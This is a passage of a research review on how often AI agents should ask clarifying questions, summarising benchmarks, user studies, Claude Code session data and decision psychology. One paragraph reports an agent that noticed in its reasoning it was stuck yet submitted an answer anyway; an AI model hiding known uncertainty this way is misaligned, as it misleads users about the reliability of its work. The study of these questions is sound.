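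None of these penalties for asking questions is based on measuring how people feel about being asked. As in other tests with simulated users, every hidden detail also has a predetermined answer.

Only *Ambig-SWE* checks whether agents ask about complete tasks. *LHAW* comes close because it includes "benign" tasks, which lack a detail but which agents reliably complete anyway. To identify them, *LHAW* ran agents on each incomplete task several times. It called the missing detail critical if every attempt failed, and the task divergent if only some did. These results are a better guide to how useful a question would be than the wording of the request, since a missing detail can be easy to guess.

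### What the answers add

Vijayvargiya and colleagues first required the agents to ask questions. With the answers, the agents fixed up to 74% more of the bugs in the shortened reports than agents that could not ask. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the complete reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own. This shows how much agents could gain by asking, but they almost never asked without explicit encouragement.

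*SWE-Clar* provides the best evidence on current models. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the cheapest models it covers, completed 6% of the tasks without contacting the client, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. The corresponding figures for GLM-5.3 Flash were 5%, 39%, and 71%. Asking questions therefore closed 62% of the gap between no contact and full requirements for Luna, and 52% for Flash.

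The strongest models did better. GPT-6 Astra passed every test on 67 of the 100 tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 63 and Claude Fable 5.1 on 60. A hundred tasks are too few to rank the three with confidence, and Astra helped write the tasks, the tests and the reference answers.

All nine agents in *SWE-Clar* could ask unlimited questions and were instructed to settle the important details. Yet by the time they stopped asking, the simulated client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. These figures probably overstate the problem, because a requirement counted as disclosed only when the client had stated every material part of it, and agents could work out some requirements from the files they already had. But Luna completed 26 more tasks when it had the full requirements, so it would often have benefited from information it never obtained. This is the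 best evidence that current models still ask too few questions, at least when the number of questions is unlimited.

Most of the difficulty was in getting the information, but agents also made mistakes about what they had been told. In a run separate from the coding, the researchers quizzed each agent about the requirements. Of the requirements that the client had fully disclosed, agents described 3% to 6% wrongly and left something important out of another 2% to 15%.

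*ClarEval* adds that agents often notice what is missing only after the conversation has started. GPT-5-Coder identified 66% of the missing technical details in its first reply but had recovered 95% by the end. It needed 1.5 turns on average to obtain a detail, while Qwen2.5-Coder needed 2.4. These averages are meaningful only alongside the share of details recovered, because they cover only the details an agent obtained. An agent that got one detail in the first turn and then gave up would have a perfect score for speed.

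### Both errors in one model

Trinh and colleagues tested models from earlier in 2026 and found much lower success rates. With complete information, the models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the coding tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to notice what information was missing and ask for it, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, solving 39% of the database tasks and 9% of the coding tasks according to the paper's table, or 38% and 12% according to its text. The worst results were 5% and 1%.

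Part of this collapse occurred because an agent had to resolve every gap in a task to pass, and the average task had nearly four. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. An agent with a 61% chance of finding each of four independent gaps would find all four only 14% of the time.

Models missed gaps and asked irrelevant questions in the same set of tasks, so a model can ask both too little and too much. In the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps, and 45% of its questions matched no gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59% of the gaps, but 64% of its questions matched none. In the coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 65% of the gaps, and 74% of its questions matched none. The simulated user replied "irrelevant question" to any question that wasn't about a planted gap, so a human colleague might have been happy to answer some of the questions counted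 as irrelevant.

Trinh and colleagues use a score called Ask-F1 to penalize agents both for asking too little and for asking too much. It is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of gaps the agent asked about) and precision (the share of its questions that matched a gap), so it is low if either is low. An agent therefore cannot earn a high score by asking about everything. One that found four of five gaps by asking 50 questions would have a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, for a score of 14.5%. But the score treats every gap as equally important, even though the value of asking about a gap depends on what happens if the agent guesses wrong.

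Instructions can shift a model between asking too little and asking too much. In their second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each agent a random mix of shortened and complete bug reports. The mildest instructions told the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest told it that asking was critical to success. The table gives the percentage of shortened reports on which each agent failed to ask, then the percentage of complete reports on which it asked anyway.

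| Model | Mild encouragement | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 / 8 | 42 / 10 | 18 / 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81 / 0 | 9 / 24 | 10 / 36 |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31 / 30 | 83 / 8 | 94 / 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 / 46 | 9 / 95 | 6 / 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked too little when mildly encouraged to ask questions and too much when strongly encouraged. As encouragement increased, Llama went from asking almost at random to asking about nearly everything, while DeepSeek-v2 asked less. Qwen 3 Coder never asked. Only Claude Sonnet 4 clearly got better at telling shortened reports from complete ones. This was an easy version of the problem, since the shortened reports were obviously less detailed. All five models are now old, so the table is more useful for showing how asking too little trades off against asking too much than for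 ranking current models.

The asking rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how good a model is at asking. With moderate encouragement, Llama asked on about 93% of all reports and chose correctly whether to ask on 47%, slightly worse than chance. Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked on about 58% and chose correctly on 84%. Strong encouragement raised Claude's asking rate to 63%, but its accuracy fell to 76%.

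How much needless questions matter depends on how often requests are incomplete. Half of the reports in this experiment were incomplete, but suppose that in ordinary use only 10 requests in 100 lack something important. With mild encouragement, Claude Sonnet 3.5 would fail to ask about 8 of those 10 and would ask no needless questions. With moderate encouragement, it would miss only about 1, but it would also ask needless questions in response to about 22 clear requests. Preventing 7 missed questions would then be worth 22 needless ones only if a missed question does at least three times as much harm as a needless one. It probably does when the user requests an irreversible deletion, but probably not when the user wants a list of films.

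*LHAW* shows that it can be hard to tell whether a model asks too little or too much. On tasks that required online tools, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%. Access to the user raised the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts by 32 percentage points for both models. GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions for the same gain, so on this evidence it asked too much.

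On coding tasks, the same habit helped GPT-5.2, which asked in 81% of attempts and went from solving 69% of the tasks to solving 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% and gained nothing from having a user available. Trinh and colleagues suggest that coding might discourage questions because models have learned a lot about common engineering practice and can always produce a plausible guess, even when it is wrong for the task.

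A model that reviewed the conversations in *LHAW* also found both errors in the same agents. It judged that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of the attempts where the agent asked any questions, and too little in 21%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 15% and 25%. When GPT-5.2 asked questions but still failed the task, the rates were 46% and 36%. These figures understate how often agents ask too little, because they exclude attempts in which the agent asked nothing.

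### When the user's time is valuable

The value-of-information rule implies that an assistant should ask less when the user is busy. *LHAW* tested this by changing how Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions described the user. One version described a supervisor who was sitting in on the session to answer questions, and told the agent not to guess. Another described a user who was working on something else but available. A third described a busy executive, and told the agent to interrupt only to prevent a factual failure and to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. The agent made 300 attempts with each version and 300 with the original instructions, which did not mention the user's time.

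The agent asked the supervisor 266 questions, the available user 241 and the executive 124. With the original instructions, it asked 186. Without asking any questions, it reached 39.3% of the tasks' checkpoints on average. Asking the executive raised this by 16.7 percentage points, and asking the supervisor raised it by 25.6.

Extra questions became less useful as their number grew. The agent asked 62 more questions with the original instructions than it asked the executive, and scored 6.6 points higher. It asked the supervisor another 80 and gained only 2.3 points more. The first 62 extra questions added about four times as much per question as the next 80. The exact ratio isn't reliable because these were separate runs, but an agent that asks its most useful questions first would produce this pattern.

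The agent also asked more when the missing detail mattered. It averaged 0.99 questions per attempt when a critical detail was missing and the supervisor was waiting, and 0.22 when the task was benign and the user was the executive. Both differences are in the right direction, according to the theory.

However, the agent was explicitly instructed not to guess for the supervisor and to make assumptions for the executive, so the results may show only that it followed instructions. In a harder test, the agent would learn that the user is about to board a flight and have to work out how that should affect its questions.

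### Before the work or during it

Users can most conveniently answer questions at the start, before they leave the agent to work, but the agent may not yet know what to ask. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 their database tasks without access to the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" in motor races seems complete until the agent looks for a definition of "quick" and finds none.

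Li and colleagues found what looks like the opposite in *SWE-Clar*. Under their standard rules, the agent could inspect the client's files and ask questions, but it had to finish asking before it wrote any software. When the agent could keep asking as it worked, GPT-5.6 Luna's completion rate fell from 49% of the tasks to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's fell from 39% to 13%. Both also understood the requirements less well at the end.

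This is surprising, because an agent that may ask at any time can still choose to ask everything first. An ideal agent could not do worse with that extra freedom, so these two agents must have used it badly. Li and colleagues suggest that new answers kept arriving while the code was changing, and that the agents confused abandoned assumptions with current requirements. The agents may also have put off some questions and never asked them. The comparison covered only two of the smaller models, so stronger ones might do better.

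The two results are compatible if models should first look for the answer themselves, then ask about what is still unclear before they start building. Claude Sonnet 4 did roughly this in *Ambig-SWE*, exploring the code first and then asking about what it couldn't find there, averaging 4.0 questions per report. When Qwen 3 Coder had to ask, it did so immediately. It averaged 6.0 questions, including some it could have answered by reading the code, and learned only slightly more than Claude did.

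Some questions will still come up late. In the real client-freelancer conversations behind *SWE-Clar*, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the opening request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came later, and an agent that can't ask questions once it has started would have to guess at them.

### Do rewards discourage questions?

The usual explanation for under-asking is that developers train it into models. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further with rewards, often based on which replies people prefer. Su and Cardie argue that people tend to reward a complete answer over an admission that the request was unclear, and that models therefore learn not to express uncertainty.

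Suppose someone compares two replies to a request for a wedding speech, one with a full draft and one that asks about the tone. If they see only those two replies, they see the inconvenience of the question but not the better speech that might have followed, so they may prefer the draft. A model trained on many such choices would plausibly learn to write a draft instead of asking.

But Su and Cardie did not test this. They compared how models judge questions with how models answer them, and did not examine human ratings or compare models before and after training. Direct evidence would have to come from the ratings. Researchers could take unclear requests for which one reply asks a clarifying question and another guesses the intent, see which reply people prefer, and check whether the preference changes once people can read the rest of each conversation. If people still preferred the guess,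 they might want models to under-ask, or at least think they do.

A simpler version of the argument doesn't depend on human ratings. Trinh and colleagues point out that most coding tests provide complete instructions and score only the finished code. An agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly earns the same score as one that asked about it. If developers also train their models on tasks like these, asking questions takes time and earns no reward.

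Some evidence on how agents fail fits the idea that models hide what they know. Trinh and colleagues classified more than 3,600 failed attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed because it didn't act in line with what was required of it. In 45% of these failures, it recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. GPT models, by contrast, mostly reasoned from a wrong belief and showed no sign of having noticed a gap. Rewarding a model for admitting doubt might not help much if it has no doubt to admit. It would first have to get better at noticing that something is missing.

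A general reward for complete answers also doesn't easily explain why models differ so much. On the coding tasks in *LHAW*, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and Gemini 3 Flash in none, although both had the same instruction to ask for missing details. In *Ambig-SWE*, Qwen 3 Coder never asked of its own accord, even when told that questions were critical to success. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think it had learned a rigid routine for fixing bugs, since it sometimes asked the user where a file was, got the answer, and then searched for the file anyway. Rewards may well contribute in each case, but the details of a developer's training seem to matter more than any preference that all human raters share.

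### Training models to ask

If rewards can discourage a model from asking questions, changing them should make it ask more. Trinh and colleagues tried this with Qwen3 32B, a fairly small model. They trained one copy on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, then tested each on 30 new tasks of both kinds.

During training, the model received 0.3 points for a question that matched a planted gap. It lost 0.1 for an irrelevant question or one that repeated an earlier topic. At the end of the task, it received up to 1 more point, depending on the share of gaps it had found.

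With these numbers, finding a gap in a task with four gaps earns the model 0.3 points immediately and another 0.25 at the end, while a wasted question loses 0.1. The model therefore gains points on average by asking whenever a question has more than about a 15% chance of matching a gap. It could waste five questions for each useful one and still gain points overall. Trinh and colleagues chose these values to encourage exploration, not because users would accept that many needless questions.

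Even so, the trained models found a larger share of the gaps, a larger share of their questions were relevant, and they completed more tasks. The copy trained on databases also improved on coding, and the copy trained on coding improved on databases, though each improved more on the kind of task it had trained on. These gains are better evidence of progress than a higher asking rate would be, and they agree with the photograph experiment by M R and colleagues.

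Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty that it could not resolve alone. The improvement across both kinds of task supports this, but it could also have another explanation. Every task in training and testing contained at least three gaps, so the model could have learned that something is always missing and that it should keep looking until it finds out what. That habit would help with any task from the same collection but would be a nuisance when nothing was missing.

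To tell the two apart, researchers would have to test the trained model on complete tasks, where the right number of questions is zero. Training a model not to ask needless questions may be hard, since Saparina and Lapata's model still added needless interpretations to clear requests despite its training. Training should probably also include complete tasks, in roughly the proportion that people send them, and penalize needless questions according to how much they bother the people who answer them.

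## What questions cost the people who answer them

The value-of-information rule subtracts a single cost for each question, but for a real person that cost has several parts. Reading and answering a question takes time. If the person has moved on to something else, the question also interrupts that work, and they may have to remember what they originally wanted before they can reply. A needless question is irritating even if it takes two seconds. People may also answer the tenth question less carefully than the first, so a long series of questions could lead to worse answers.

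Answering questions can take longer than writing a description and still be less frustrating. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people described what they wanted from a social media feed, either by answering a language model's questions or by writing a structured description themselves. The interview took longer, but participants found it slightly less frustrating (3.4 against 4.0 on a scale from 0 to 20) and felt less time pressure (2.8 against 3.9). One person who wrote their own description said they hadn't known what to write at first. All of these ratings were low, so neither method bothered people much.

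### Finding a product by answering questions

*An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020) tested how many questions people will answer and how well they answer them. The participants were all workers with strong records on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, and each earned $2.50.

Participants chose a category of Amazon products they knew well, and the system randomly assigned them a product from it. They read the product's title and description and could swap it for another if it was unfamiliar. The product then disappeared, and the system tried to find it by asking whether various terms were relevant, to which participants could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". Someone looking for a set of children's chopsticks, for example, had to say whether "rosewood" was relevant. After each answer, participants saw the 16 products the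 system ranked highest, along with the next question, and they could stop whenever they liked. To maximise information gain, the system always asked the question that came closest to splitting the remaining probability in half.

In one version of the experiment, the system used the correct answer regardless of what the participant clicked, which shows how people behave when the questions work as well as possible. In the other, the system used whatever answer the participant gave.

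| | System used correct answers | System used participants' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 53 | 48 |
| Average questions answered per product | 11.4 | 21 |
| Median questions answered per product | 7 | 14 |
| Wrong answers | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| "Not sure" answers | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Median time per answer | 5.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
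| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

These figures come from the longer version of the paper. The conference version, *An Empirical Study on Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, covers only the system that used correct answers, so its figures are 11 questions, 17% wrong answers and 84% of users finding the system helpful.

Participants took about 7 seconds on average to answer each question, so 11 questions take less than a minute and a half. The 21 questions in the other version would take only a little over two minutes, yet a third of the participants in that version said they stopped because they were tired of answering. They minded the questions more than the time alone would suggest.

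Participants whose answers counted made fewer mistakes but answered nearly twice as many questions. Zou and colleagues think they got more questions because their mistakes confused the system, which then took longer to find the product. If so, a wrong answer makes the result worse and also leads to more questions, which are probably less relevant. However, Zou and colleagues don't report assigning people to the two versions at random, so some of the difference in fatigue may come from who was in each group.

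Participants in this experiment answered every question from a description they had just read, so they didn't need preferences of their own. Those who answered wrongly had forgotten or misread the description, or misunderstood the question. Almost all the answers to a few questions were wrong, which suggests that those questions were unclear. The 12–17% is therefore not an estimate of how often shoppers answer without knowing what they want. Real shoppers might make fewer of these mistakes, since people know their own needs better than a description they have read once. But they could also answer confidently about features they have never thought about, which this experiment could not detect.

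Reporting errors are still a serious problem for an assistant, since a 17% error rate more than halves the value of the question about the film budget. Wrong answers would also be hard to identify by timing, since they took about as long on average as right ones (7.1 and 6.6 seconds). Participants took noticeably longer, 10.8 seconds, only when they answered "not sure".

Zou and colleagues found that the share of wrong answers stayed at a similar level throughout the conversation, which is some evidence against the idea that fatigue makes people careless. But participants could stop at any time, and the tired ones presumably did, so only those still willing to continue answered a thirtieth question. In a form that everyone has to complete, tired people would keep answering, and their answers might well be worse. Clicking "no" to "rosewood" is also easier than deciding on the tone of a wedding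 speech, so the finding may not hold for harder questions.

The number of questions people answered is also hard to apply to ordinary shopping. About half of the participants who used the system with correct answers said they would be willing to answer 6 to 10 questions to find a product. But they were paid workers who had agreed to look for something they didn't need. A shopper at home cares more about the product but has no obligation to finish, and can type a different search instead.

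### Good questions and poor ones

A question's effect on the person answering it also depends on its quality. Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023), in *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, found that good questions made people more successful in web searches and more satisfied. Poor and mediocre questions did harm, and the researchers suggest that people might be better off with no questions than with these.

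*Asking Clarifying Questions*, by Zou, Sun and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 89 participants searched the web for information on topics such as a holiday in Bellevue, Washington. One good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", with the city in Washington among the possible answers. A poor one was "What would you like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York?" Participants could ignore the questions, which appeared above the search results. They clicked on an answer to about a quarter of the poor questions and nearly two-thirds of the good ones.

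The table compares searches without questions to searches that showed questions of only one quality.

| Questions shown | Satisfaction (1–5) | Relevant pages found | Time | Relevant pages per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 1.86 | 67 seconds | 1.7 |
| Only poor | 3.00 | 2.17 | 69 seconds | 1.9 |
| Only mediocre | 3.63 | 1.58 | 56 seconds | 1.7 |
| Only good | 3.65 | 2.96 | 90 seconds | 2.0 |

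With good questions, participants searched for 23 seconds longer and found about one more relevant page. The extra time was not purely a burden, because people kept searching while it was going well. Participants who saw only poor questions were the least satisfied, even though they found slightly more than those who saw none. That would be expected if poor questions irritated people regardless of how they affected the results. However, the paper doesn't mark any of the differences in this table as statistically significant, and participants had only four search tasks to choose from, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

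Some participants saw a question with every search, whatever the question's quality. They found 1.2 to 1.4 relevant pages per minute, fewer than people who saw no questions. They also spent longer on the task and made more than twice as many searches. It is hard to know how much the questions lengthened the sessions, because longer sessions with more searches also produced more questions.

A poor question may also affect how people respond to the next one. Participants spent an average of 18 seconds on a results page with a good question if the previous question had been poor, and 31 seconds if it had been good.

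An assistant can't always tell whether the question it is about to ask is a good one. The question about Bellevue Hospital would have been good for someone who wanted to visit a patient there. It was poor only because the participants had a different Bellevue in mind, which is what the system was supposed to find out. The expected burden of a question therefore depends partly on the chance that it will seem irrelevant to the user. That chance is higher for a narrow question based on a guess than for one that lists the main possibilities.

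Researchers can also ask people directly whether a question is annoying. In *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), for example, participants read users' messages and judged whether a follow-up question felt annoying, burdensome, invasive or unsafe. This is an easy way to find questions that almost nobody would welcome. But the participants were reading someone else's conversation and had no task of their own to finish, so they had little reason to mind the delay a question causes.

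### When people stop checking

One drawback of asking questions is easy to miss because the people it affects are pleased with the assistant. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing an apartment or arranging for a new smart lock. Every decision had three firm requirements. Half the participants received the assistant's answer immediately, and the other half first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences.

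Zheng and colleagues prepared the answers in advance so that two of the three each participant received broke one of the requirements. In the smart lock task, for example, the assistant might ask whether the participant would rather install the lock themselves or have someone else do it. A faulty answer would follow that preference but propose a lock that took two weeks to arrive, although the instructions required installation within a week.

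Participants who answered questions were more satisfied with the assistant and felt that it understood them better. But they averaged 55 seconds reviewing each of the assistant's answers, compared with 81 seconds for participants who were asked no questions. They also accepted 52% of the faulty answers without asking for changes, compared with 39%. They accepted 60% of answers with a fault in a part of the decision that a question had covered, and 43% of answers with a fault elsewhere. Someone who has just told the assistant how they want a lock installed may assume that it has taken care of the installation.

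The questions mainly made participants more willing to accept any answer, rather than worse at distinguishing good answers from bad ones. Participants accepted 76% of the correct answers after questions, compared with 61% without them. The gap between their acceptance of correct and faulty answers was 24 percentage points with questions and 22 without. Some of the increased acceptance was justified, because the answers after questions followed participants' preferences on the points they had been able to comment on, while without questions the system chose between the options at random.

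Whether clarifying questions are worth asking depends on how often the assistant makes mistakes. Two-thirds of the answers in the experiment were faulty, far more than users would tolerate in a real product. If only 10 in 100 were faulty and people accepted answers at the same rates as in the experiment, then for every 100 answers, asking questions first would lead them to accept about 14 more correct ones and one more faulty one. That is a good trade for someone choosing earbuds but may not be for someone choosing a car.

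The usual calculation of a question's value leaves out this effect because it assumes that a question changes only what the assistant knows. In this experiment, questions also made users less likely to correct mistakes in the assistant's answer. A study that measured only users' time would count the 26 fewer seconds they spent reviewing as time saved.

An assistant that asks fewer questions can leave the user with more wrong guesses to correct. In *RecalibrateGPT* (2026), 12 heavy users of language models gave examples of corrections they often had to retype, and one complained of "retyping the same constraints because the answer drifted". The study asked about frustrations, so the examples can't show how common the problem is or whether questions would have been less annoying. Still, acting first takes little effort from the user only if they can correct a mistake once, rather than again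 three messages later because the assistant has forgotten the correction.

### Interrupting other work

None of these experiments measured how much of a burden a question is to someone who is busy with something else. The participants had set aside time for the study and were waiting for the next screen. Those conditions match web search or a short chatbot conversation reasonably well, but they poorly represent the use of an agent that works on its own while the user writes an email or goes to lunch.

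For such a user, the few seconds it takes to answer may be the smallest part of the burden. They have to stop what they are doing, remember the task and perhaps look at what the agent has done so far. If they don't see the question, the agent may do nothing until they come back, so a question that takes five seconds to answer could delay the result by an hour.

Some indirect evidence suggests that people dislike compulsory steps. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) tested ways of making people read a privacy policy before they could use an app. More participants reported that the process was a burden when it forced them to look at more of the material and repeat steps. The association was modest (0.22, where 0 is no association and 1 is a perfect one). Privacy policies are much duller than most clarifying questions, but both can delay people from doing what they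 wanted to do.

### Clicks on Bing's questions

Another weakness of laboratory studies is that participants know they are in a study. Records of ordinary use avoid this problem. In *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020) analysed an early set of such records from the search engine Bing. For some searches, Bing showed a question and two to five clickable answers above the results. The records covered 74.6 million appearances of these questions, across more than 5.5 million different searches.

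The published click rates are only relative, so they show which questions people answered most often but not what share of people answered any. Questions worded like "What are you trying to do?" received up to six times as many clicks as ones of the form "Which ___ do you mean?"

Users were about half as likely to answer a clarifying question when their search terms had several meanings as when their topic had several aspects. This is surprising, since ambiguous terms seem to need clarification most. Zamani and colleagues suggest that one meaning is usually much more popular than the others, so the first results already cover what most people want. If so, users skipped questions when the search engine's best guess was good enough, roughly in line with the value-of-information rule.

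Users could easily skip the question because the results were already on the page. An unneeded question takes almost no effort when the user can ignore it, but a chatbot that replies with only a question doesn't give the user that option.

Zamani and colleagues also looked for signs of dissatisfaction, such as leaving a page quickly or immediately typing a similar search. These were 16.6% less common in sessions where people used the clarifying questions than on Bing overall. They point out that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because Bing showed no question for many searches. The people who clicked may also have done so because the question happened to suit them.

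### When Claude Code stops to ask

The best recent records come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined half a million sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic had Claude, rather than people, classify the sessions. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users' interruptions also increased with task complexity, but more slowly than Claude's questions.

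On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to a blog post by the software company Cosmic. A turn is the period from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic's original report includes a chart of both rates, but its text gives neither percentage and supports only the general pattern. Cosmic's figures are plausible, and they fit a summary of the research reposted by CFA UK, a professional body for investors, which says that Claude asked more than twice as often as people interrupted on these tasks.

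Only 13% of these stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 21% were to gather diagnostic information or test results, 12% to get missing passwords or access, and 11% to get approval before acting. Offering a choice may also help settle the user's intent, but it can raise a matter the user has never considered. A request for a password has a definite answer, and the agent often can't continue without it.

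Users most often interrupted Claude to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). A well-timed question might have prevented some of these. In another 5%, users changed the requirements partway through. A question at the start might not have prevented those interruptions, because the users may not yet have known what they wanted.

The records also hint at how much people mind interruptions. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can turn this off. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to prefer stepping in when something goes wrong to approving every step in advance.

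A permission request stops the work, as a clarifying question does. Experienced users were willing to give up a safeguard to avoid these requests. They may also have learned to trust Claude, which would have made the requests less useful to them as well as more annoying. Anthropic can't separate the two explanations with these records.

When Claude stops to ask a question, how much it disrupts the user probably depends on how long Claude has been working. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so the user was probably still watching. By early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people would watch for that long. Anthropic didn't report how long users took to answer Claude's questions, which would have been the most useful number for estimating how much the questions disrupted them.

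Even complete records wouldn't show whether a question was needed, because they wouldn't show what Claude would have done without the answer or whether the user would have been happy with it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Claude asks more questions on complex tasks, which is encouraging, but an agent that asked pointless questions whenever a task was long would produce the same pattern.

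It is also hard to tell from a click whether someone thought about the answer. Zamani and colleagues compared Bing questions that differed only in the order of two neighbouring answers. Answers tended to get more clicks when they were further to the left or took up more space on the screen, so at least some users were clicking on whatever caught their eye.

The users who disliked a question most may leave no useful record. Someone who closes Bing in annoyance and someone who finds what they need in the first result both leave the question unanswered, so a missing click doesn't distinguish them. A programmer who gives up on Claude Code after its third question doesn't explain why. In the product-search experiment, by contrast, Zou and colleagues could ask everyone who finished why they had stopped, which is how they learned about the fatigue.

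### Choosing a number for the cost

Dong and colleagues assumed a penalty of 0.01 to 0.20 points per question in their guessing games, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues assumed 0.0005 in their household test. The studies of real users don't support any of these figures, because they measured time, satisfaction and reasons for stopping, but not how much worse a result people would accept to avoid a question.

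The time an answer takes gives a rough estimate of its cost. If a user values their time at $30 an hour, a 7-second answer costs them about 6 cents. For a good wedding speech worth $50 to them, that is about 0.1% of its value, or 0.001 points on a scale where a good result scores 1. For a list of films worth 50 cents, it is 0.12 points. These costs differ by a factor of 100, even before counting irritation or interruption. The numbers in the two papers are therefore plausible, but a number that suits one task could be badly wrong for another.

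A fixed penalty per question also gives an assistant no reason to ask its questions together. Suppose each interruption takes two minutes to recover from and each answer takes 7 seconds. Three questions sent together would take 141 seconds of the user's time, while three sent at different times would take 381. A better model would have one penalty for interrupting and a smaller one for each question, and would raise both when earlier questions had seemed irrelevant to the user. It would also apply a much smaller penalty to a question that comes with a usable draft, because the user can ignore the question.

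To estimate these burdens, researchers could have an assistant offer users a choice during real work between answering a question and getting a draft immediately, and tell them how likely the draft is to be wrong. If people start to prefer the question once the chance of a mistake reaches 10%, that threshold measures the burden of answering in the same units as the value of the result. The test would have to include people who are busy with something else, because interruptions harm them most. It would still miss the harm that Zheng and colleagues found. People who check an answer less carefully after a question are unlikely to consider this when deciding whether they want one.

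## Experiments in which the question forms the answer

In the product-search experiment, a wrong answer was a mistake about an assigned product. Psychologists have studied the harder case of constructed preferences for decades, in which people answer readily but may have had no preference until someone asked.

Baruch Fischhoff's 1991 paper *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* contrasts two views. The first is that people already have values that cover most questions, so a researcher only has to ask clearly. The second is that people have a few basic values and work out anything more specific when a question comes up. The sibling with a wedding speech to write may love their late father and also want a cheerful evening, but neither value settles whether the speech should mention him. *Measuring Labile Values* warns that the questioner can then influence the answer considerably,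 and can introduce systematic errors or push people towards extreme judgements.

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviews the evidence that a question can help form its answer. Most of this evidence relies on *procedure invariance*, the principle that equivalent ways of asking about the same options should give the same ranking. Someone who prefers a red coat to a blue one should choose the red coat when offered both, and name a higher price for it when valuing each coat separately. If the two methods give opposite rankings, at least one of them is influencing the answer, not just measuring a preference.

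The way a question is asked can change the answer even when the stakes are high. *Making Better Decisions* (Johnson, Steffel and Goldstein, 2005) describes a study in which 63 men aged 55 to 75 valued states of health connected with prostate cancer. The men rated each state on a scale, and also said how much of their lifespan they would give up to live in perfect health instead. Only two of them ranked the states identically both ways. The two methods led to different treatment recommendations for between 21% and 52% of the men, depending on how severe the cancer was assumed to be.

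### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The classic failure of procedure invariance is the *preference reversal*. One bet offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Another offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94, but the first bet is much safer.

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed 173 students 12 pairs of bets, each made up of a safe bet and a long shot, and asked which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, the students imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. In the six pairs with reported results, the students had chosen the safe bet 51% of the time but put a higher price on the long shot 88% of the time. They priced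 the long shot higher in 83% of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet, but priced the safe bet higher in only 6% of the cases where they had chosen the long shot.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. Starting from $16 therefore gives a higher price than starting from $4. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so people give more weight to the chance of winning. Slovic reports later support for this explanation. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, which are harder to convert into a price, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

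Carelessness doesn't explain the results. Random slips should produce reversals in both directions, and Lichtenstein and Slovic found that no rate of random error around a single true ranking could reproduce the pattern. The students weren't indifferent between the bets either. They rated the strength of each choice from 1 to 4, and the ratings averaged 3.10 for safe bets they later priced below the long shot and 3.06 for those they priced above it, so students could feel quite sure of a preference that the pricing question then reversed.

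Real money reduced the reversals without eliminating them. In a third experiment, 14 students received careful individual instructions, made each decision three times and then played the bets. When they chose the safe bet, they still priced the long shot higher 56% of the time. Slovic also describes a later version in a Las Vegas casino. For one pair of bets there, 88% of all participants priced the long shot higher, and so did 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet. Knowing which bet someone had chosen from that pair barely helped predict which one they would price higher.

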